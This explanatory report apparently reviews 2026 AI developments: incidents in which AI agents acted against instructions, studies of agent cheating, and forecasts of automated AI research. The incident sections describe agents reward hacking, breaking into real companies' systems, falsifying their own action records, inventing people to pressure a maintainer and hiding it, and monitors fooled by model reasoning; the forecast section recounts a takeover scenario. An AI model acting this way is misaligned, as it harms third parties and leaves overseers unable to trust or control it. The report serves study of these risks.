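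These objections are strong against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki's proposal already combined loss with other measurements. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which measurements to add and how much weight to give to loss. Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan also offers to share data with OpenAI and other companies.

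The speed-up of research is closest to the worry about self-improvement, but it's much harder to measure than loss, which a company can calculate automatically on a fixed set of text. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic estimating the pace of progress, and its staff would still not have been surprised by a speed-up factor of 1.3 or 3.

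## Incidents and experiments in which AI agents acted against instructions

Whether AI agents follow instructions matters more as AI companies delegate more work to them. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each found that agents had targeted real organisations during security tests that did not require it.

An agent might act against instructions because it has a lasting aim of its own, such as staying in operation. It might pursue a high score by means its developers didn't want, which researchers call "reward hacking". Or it might misunderstand its situation, for instance by mistaking a real company for part of an exercise. The victim suffers the same harm in each case, but the remedies differ. Clearer instructions can correct a misunderstanding, but an agent with its own aims might look for a way around them.

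### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it ran the tests without many of the safeguards in its public products. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

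Some of the tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw involved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any of the company's models before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that on 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board to share discoveries and divide up the work, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it.

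On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left exposed on the internet. The next day agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They obtained a limited amount of private data and many more credentials before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

The agents then turned to OpenAI's own networks. By 19 July they had full administrator control of a cluster of research computers. A security alert that day led OpenAI to the agents, and the next day the company connected them to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

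OpenAI could have acted sooner. Agents began leaving each other notes during training in May, and an internal team noticed some of this by the end of the month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. In early July the security team rebuilt the service that the agents had misused, which happened to erase an earlier message board. But the people leading that work did not realise how much the agents had been communicating, and the tests resumed.

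### Why the agents did it

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' attack on Hugging Face. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents, including each agent's "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. They concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how ExploitGym scored them.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read that the scorer also checked how an agent obtained its flag, so they looked for a way around that check. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first day, and the attack did not improve their scores.

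The agents were wrong about the scorer, but METR found that most of them recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined because they thought it would help the group. A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". Another agent had decided that it should not harm a real company, but when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it took this as authorisation.

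Reward hacking explains most of this, but it doesn't easily explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. OpenAI concludes that agents adopted goals from one another. A successor also took over the board founder's research and expanded it, so a shared project could outlast any agent working on it, even if no single agent had a lasting aim. Still, the projects METR describes were overwhelmingly about passing the test.

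At least 96 of the agents also falsified part of the record of their own actions. Whenever METR saw an agent discuss its reasons, the aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not a human. This is only partly reassuring, because people rely on the same records to find out what an agent has done. The falsifications METR found were small trials, though it could not rule out having missed better ones.

METR's conclusion about motive covers only the attack on Hugging Face, not the later attack on OpenAI's networks. The investigators also did not examine how training produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse. The records were so long that AI systems, which METR calls "often-unreliable", had to do much of the reading.

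OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those on the board were a small minority. But when the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack. Testing agents one at a time would probably not have shown that so many would join.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI traced part of the problem to training. The model behind most of the attack was an internal one, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company never meant to release. During a training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and training then reinforced this behaviour. Agents that were supposed to be separate also contacted each other more.

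In a test built after the incident, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT. This is evidence against a fixed drive to break into computers. The behaviour still isn't negligible, because a company that ran 100 times as many agents with this setup would see about as many compromises as without it.

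OpenAI had a system that monitors agents' chains of thought for signs of trouble, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate after tuning its monitors on this incident.

Besides pausing training, OpenAI locked away the internal model. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI is also training models to report a broken task instead of looking for a way around it, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

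In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the model deceived to get a higher score or for some other reason. The decision shows that a newer model can behave worse than its predecessor, and that a company can notice this before release and shelve the model at some commercial cost.

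### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own security test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that this search had missed. A much wider search then found no others as serious.

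Anthropic had told these agents that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected, so they had not escaped from anything. Each had to find a flag belonging to a fictional company, and the instructions set no limits on where to look.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional company in its exercise. It recognised that the company was real but carried on, in some runs because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped when it realised the target was real. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus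 4.6.

In July Anthropic judged these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to misalignment, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September because the judgement had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion only about 1% of the time. Mythos 5 could evidently recognise the real internet, but explained the signs away once it was committed to a plan.

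Anthropic then restarted the model from just before it settled on the malicious package, and edited what it had seen. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its test environment in about 45%. It refrained from publishing the package on the public internet only when told explicitly that the system was connected to it, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative.

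Instructions also lost their effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of trials when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more steps since the reminder.

Simple error is therefore a poor explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour. It explains Opus 4.7's better, because that model became much less likely to attack when it saw hints that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide anything. Anthropic was assessing its own models, and METR has agreed to investigate independently.

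The research model may have stopped the attack only by chance. When Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it continued the attack in most cases.

### Agents that tried to deceive people

On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, though the runs were not fully independent because some agents found and reused what earlier ones had left behind.

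In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. A mistake in some of the instructions also led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules. But agents broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly, so the mistake only partly explains their behavior.

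AISI thinks the deception was a by-product of persistence at the task. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls it "genie behavior". AISI can't yet say how far the agent believed that it was dealing with real people. Even so, the incident weakens one reassuring point in Anthropic's assessment, that Mythos 5 concealed nothing in Anthropic's tests. Nobody confronted the model in those tests, and in this incident it tried to hide what it had done when a person got in its way.

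### How often agents cheat

Incident reports describe the worst cases and give little evidence of how common such behaviour is. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

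| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) is the source of the figures for Claude and Grok. It also reports that several models with downloadable weights were among the worst.

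The wide range means that cheating does not simply rise with ability, which is good news in one respect. A July AISI study of five models on hacking tasks similarly found that cheating is "substantially shaped" by how developers train a model, as quoted in The Decoder. But all five models cheated, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit it when asked. AISI treats its rates as minimums, since its automatic monitor may miss some cases.

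Even at a rate of 0.8%, an organisation that ran 10,000 such tasks a day would have about 80 cases of cheating daily. Gray Swan's scenarios also test one agent at a time on ordinary jobs, so GPT-6.2 Astra's excellent score doesn't show how a thousand copies would behave on an impossible task.

Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. As the instructions became stricter, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating after being explicitly warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Four models cheated more when told not to, but each model tried each task only once per set of instructions, so this could be chance.

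### Experiments on how the behaviour arises and spreads

Developers can't determine the cause of an incident from the incident alone, because nobody knows what the same agents would have done if they had been trained differently or had worked with different agents. Experiments can test this by varying one factor at a time.

To test whether cheating in training leads to worse behaviour later, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in simulated scenarios the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems, tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly.

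The model apparently learned a general lesson from the 80 environments, that any way of getting a high score is justified. None of them needed to teach it to attack anyone. This is the best evidence so far that reward-seeking can develop into behavior that looks like power-seeking, and it is consistent with what OpenAI found while training its internal model.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how cheating spreads between AI agents, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Cheating also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat succeed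 cheated again, compared with 32% of the others.

These results help explain the Hugging Face attack. An agent that would rarely cheat alone may cheat once its peers have, even if the first one to cheat has been caught.

One objection to such experiments is that they are artificial. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 had to beat a chess program far stronger than itself. o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. But it was told only to win, so it may have treated tampering as allowed. Vaid's agents could likewise have read "passing work is accepted" as permission to cheat, although that wouldn't explain why so many copied a cheat that a reviewer had rejected.

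In Anthropic's experiment, another AI model invented the results of every action, and the training consisted entirely of flawed environments. The experiment shows what such training can do, but not how much effect a small share of flawed environments has in practice. Anthropic's re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident has a related problem. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of trials, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%, but the newer models always correctly stated first that they were in a simulation.

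The objection gives good reason not to use any of these percentages to predict behaviour in ordinary use, but much less reason to doubt that such behaviour happens at all, because Hugging Face was a real company and the agent tried to fool a real maintainer.

### What this means for more capable systems

The evidence so far suggests that agents acted against instructions mostly because they pursued a score too eagerly, and that mistakes and other agents made this worse. No incident clearly shows an AI system with a lasting aim of its own. This distinction matters for today's systems because the agents generally stopped being a threat once their runs ended or somebody cut off their access.

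The difference may shrink as systems improve. An agent pursuing a high score has a reason to control whatever produces the score and to keep people from interfering. The agents on the message board already sought passwords, computers and control over their own records, all classic instrumental goals, to score well on a benchmark. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' computers and form networks that are hard to contain.

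Better reasoning may also make oversight harder, because monitors that judge an agent by its explanations are likely to become less reliable as those explanations become more convincing. Anthropic tested a new monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, and it raised no alarm because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. A second monitor, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

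In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the METR investigators calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. The attack was unusually easy to understand afterwards because the agents wrote down what they were doing and why, but a more skilled group of agents might leave much less of a written record.

Automated AI research could make flaws in training environments harder to fix. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing these environments faster than it could check them. It stopped changing them for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of those in use. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. If AI systems build more of these environments, flaws that reward cheating could affect the next model before any person sees them.

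## Surveys, forecasts and scenario exercises

Nobody can measure in advance when AI research will be possible without people, or how fast AI would then improve. Planning for that possibility depends partly on what researchers and forecasters expect, and informed people's estimates of when it will happen differ by more than twenty years.

### Interviews with 25 AI researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

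Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI first becomes an excellent programmer and speeds up researchers who still check its work. It then handles parts of a project while people choose the direction, and finally it runs whole research cycles alone. One professor said that people would be the bottleneck at that stage and companies would try to remove them.

Only two of the researchers clearly rejected recursive self-improvement, but 16 had doubts about explosive growth. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, lead author Field (2026) explains that the dispute is over whether the gains compound, which is the "recursive" part, rather than over self-improvement itself. The most common reason for doubt was that AI may need a breakthrough in something like memory, creativity or research taste. Developers can't easily train AI to recognise a great idea, because even experienced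 scientists can't reliably pick one in advance.

Programming milestones came up most often. One professor suggested 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, and several people chose a METR time horizon of 40 hours. Others suggested a demonstration, such as an AI training a model of seven billion parameters with very little help. A doctoral student proposed a harder test, in which an AI invents a new training method and shows that it works on a model of about 30 billion parameters.

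One company researcher guessed that the 40-hour horizon was about five doublings away, at four months each, which would put it in spring 2027. METR's November figure of 27 hours is just over half a doubling short of 40, so the milestone may arrive a few months early, although METR has changed its tasks since the interview. Reaching it would support the expected path but wouldn't show that the gains compound.

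Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Participants suggested that believers are more likely to join the companies, that people inside have watched progress beat expectations, and that the companies gain from hype. Academics aren't neutral either, since they face pressure in the other direction. One said that raising the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

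Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed to take part. They found ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from an AI safety training programme. People who already worried about the subject may have been more willing to talk, so "20 of 25" doesn't mean that 80% of AI researchers share the worry. The interviews are better evidence of why experts disagree than of how many hold each view.

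### METR's pilot forecasting study

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters for probabilities. The main question was whether AI would advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The study measured progress in "effective compute", which combines hardware and algorithms. A model trained with twice the compute and an algorithm twice as efficient counts as a fourfold advance.

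The experts' median probability for this threefold acceleration was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' to 20.5%. A good test of whether AI can do such projects could therefore settle much of their disagreement. Even if it can, the typical participant thought a threefold acceleration before 2029 was unlikely, either because something else would hold progress back or because there was too little time.

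The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of world energy use in a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap did not close even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean AGI, while the superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects.

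These medians come from 18 people, some of whose answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and METR calls the results only suggestive. The acceleration threshold will be hard to meet. It requires six years of progress at the old pace within two years, and the last period that counts is 2027 to 2028. If AI advances at twice the old pace in 2027, it must advance at four times the old pace in 2028. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled covers only one company and uses a later baseline, so it doesn't show that the world is on course to meet the threshold.

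### The chain of events in AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of an intelligence explosion. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher by September, and by the end of the year a superintelligence that beats the best people at nearly every intellectual task. Each system does the research for the next one, so each takes less time to develop than the last.

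In the AI 2027 scenario, China hacks OpenBrain and steals its leading model early in 2027, which turns a race between companies into a contest between states. Strategic skill matters later, when the superhuman AI researcher turns out to be misaligned. It pretends to comply, quietly undermines its overseers, and prepares to shape its successor to its own aims. In one of the two endings, the successor gains influence over the government by being useful and persuasive, long before it uses force.

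The early part of this chain is much better supported than the later part, because no test has yet shown that an AI can carry out the kind of long-range strategy that the takeover requires.

The *AI 2027* scenario places the intelligence explosion earlier than its authors' median forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of them, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028 before publication, though 2027 remained his single most likely year. The others had later medians, and the post suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

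### How its dates have held up

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the *AI 2027* scenario. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue, however, was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) raised the overall estimate to 70–90%.

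According to a critique on Second Thoughts, the 65% mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres, while the measured speed-up of AI research was only 17% of the prediction. This objection is serious because the speed-up drives everything later in the scenario. According to a reply, revenue, which depends on whether customers find AI useful, had since exceeded the prediction.

The authors moved their own forecast dates later, then earlier again. In the table, an "automated coder" is an AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

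| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo's median: 2028 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: 2029; Lifland's: early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors: likely in 2027 |

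In January, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now expected superintelligence in 2034. The April figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The November revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. All its forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

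METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for the revision. Its central estimates were that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From these, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7), which put the real speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Even in the most aggressive version of their own model, from less than three months earlier, the probability of such a speed-up was under 4%.

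They then made several simple extrapolations, which put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. These results agree fairly well, but most depend on recent data from one company. If Anthropic's pace had risen by a factor of only 1.3, which METR would not have found surprising, the same calculation would give an AI speed-up of just 1.2. The group also could not determine why its earlier model was wrong, which is a reason for caution about the corrected one.

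Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that automated AI research may be near but says METR's report is not evidence for the next step. An AI could surpass every AI researcher and still lack the data it needs to master law, management or medicine. The AI Futures model treats that step as more AI research, an assumption that people with later forecasts usually dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

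### The spread among individual forecasters

Other forecasters differ widely, partly because they are forecasting different things. Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave their estimates in a debate with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the forecast by Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Digg reported in November 2026 on Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) gives the result from LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters.

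| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | Over 50% before 2028; provisionally 65% |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
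| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| LEAP panel | AI better than the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | Median of 2050 |

Different evidence can't easily explain the gap between Legg's forecast and LEAP's, but Legg's is for "minimal" AGI, a much lower standard. LEAP also ran its survey in April and May 2026, before the autumn's mathematical proofs and METR's report. Forecasts that don't define AGI are even harder to compare. Lee criticises the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, for predicting "AGI 2027" without stating what would count as AGI.

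Patel's forecast changed most visibly. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he says AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. In three years, models had gone from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts that they are much better at solving stated problems than at finding new fields of enquiry. But he argues that an AI that keeps trying combinations of existing ideas could achieve even more in AI research than in mathematics, because AI companies mainly want training methods that work, whereas mathematicians want understanding.

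This argument is strong for ideas that researchers can test with little compute, but weaker for ideas that only show their value in a large training run. Patel (2026) also agrees, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, that today's models lack basic learning abilities that many ordinary jobs require. His forecast depends on automated research supplying those abilities.

Erdil doubts that part. With compute and real-world data roughly fixed, better AI would have to keep finding better software over many orders of magnitude, and he thinks the evidence is too thin to consider this likely. Historical estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, which supports his caution. Kokotajlo expects current weaknesses, such as the need for huge amounts of data, to disappear quickly once AI does all the research. Still, they agreed that even a 20% chance would require a serious plan.

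### A warning from OpenAI's chief scientist

Jakub Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* in September 2026, on the same day as OpenAI's progress report on self-improvement. According to Mowshowitz (2026), Pachocki writes that internal results lead him to expect recursive self-improvement within a few years, and that he thinks no one is prepared for it. He argues that companies have so far steered progress towards self-improvement and could steer it differently. He says OpenAI would hold back further scaling if necessary, but he wants international coordination because he thinks no company can manage the danger alone.

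According to 华尔街见闻's *RSI真的来了！*, a detailed Chinese account of the essay, Pachocki chose the title because developers grow an AI through training rather than designing each part, so they don't fully understand the result. He also warns that the model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing.

Pachocki's forecast carries some weight because he has seen results that outsiders haven't. But OpenAI needs investors to believe in rapid progress, and a prediction of self-improvement helps with that. His call for limits is harder to explain as salesmanship, though rules could also burden OpenAI's competitors. Field reports similar concern among employees of frontier companies, 1,224 of whom signed a statement warning that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". They asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing it down.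 The number of signatures shows that the concern is sincere and widespread, but people with the same employer, colleagues and data can make the same mistake.

### Do institutions set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep rising quickly, but argue that how fast people and organisations change will determine when the effects arrive. They reject the choice between expecting superintelligence to remake society and expecting little to change. They take automated AI research seriously but do not assume it will lead to superintelligence, partly because they see a growing gap between AI's results on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

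Their view fits the economic evidence so far. AI has passed many benchmarks, but large effects on total employment and output have not appeared. Institutions such as hospitals and courts take longer to reorganise than developers take to release a new model.

The position is less convincing for AI research. AI companies adopt their own tools faster than almost anyone, and at Anthropic the share of work that AI did under high-level supervision rose from under 1% to more than 26% in about six months. Slow institutions also don't necessarily delay harm, since attackers benefit when repairs are slow. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's emphasis on resilience is therefore useful even to people who expect much faster progress than they do.

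### A game about working with much stronger agents

Forecasts give dates but rarely describe what work would be like in the meantime. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a game in which three people worked through how they would use agents with a time horizon 17 times as long as that of the models available in February. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, that increase would take about 15 months.

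The players stopped spending days on an idea before trying it, because they could have a first version within a couple of hours and then revise it. They spent all their time trying to understand the results when a task was well within the agents' ability, and checking the work when it was near the limit. They also had to line up enough tasks for the night, when agents could do work that would take a human perhaps 200 hours.

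METR cautiously links a seventeenfold increase in the horizon to a threefold speed-up over the February models. If that relationship holds, each doubling of the horizon would make people only about 1.3 times as fast (2^0.39 ≈ 1.31). A game with three players and imaginary agents can't establish such a number. It is more useful for identifying a likely bottleneck, since even with excellent agents, people had more results than they could properly absorb. A team under pressure to go faster could respond by checking less. The game was about a team's workload, so it gives no evidence of how rival companies or states would behave.

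### The record of past forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

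The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem on the level of a Millennium Prize was about 2054, but AI did so in 2026. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. He expected a score of 32% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 94% in September.

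This record is a good reason to discount the latest dates in the table, especially LEAP's, but a weaker reason to accept the earliest ones. Many of Todd's examples share one cause, the faster progress since 2024, so they are closer to one surprise than to dozens. Forecasters have also overestimated progress. One survey predicted 88% on SWE-bench by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 81%. The forecasts Todd scored were mostly about benchmarks and revenue, and nobody has a record of predicting intelligence explosions.

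The recent forecasts are not independent of each other. METR's report on Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast, and Patel cites the same report as evidence. Patel also thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of his essay. Forecasters who change their dates in the same month may be responding to the same piece of evidence and to each other.

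Forecasters can also overcorrect for past caution. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By March a model had reached about 12 hours, and she thought her forecast looked much too conservative. METR's November figure, measured on a harder set of tasks, was 27 hours, close to her original forecast.
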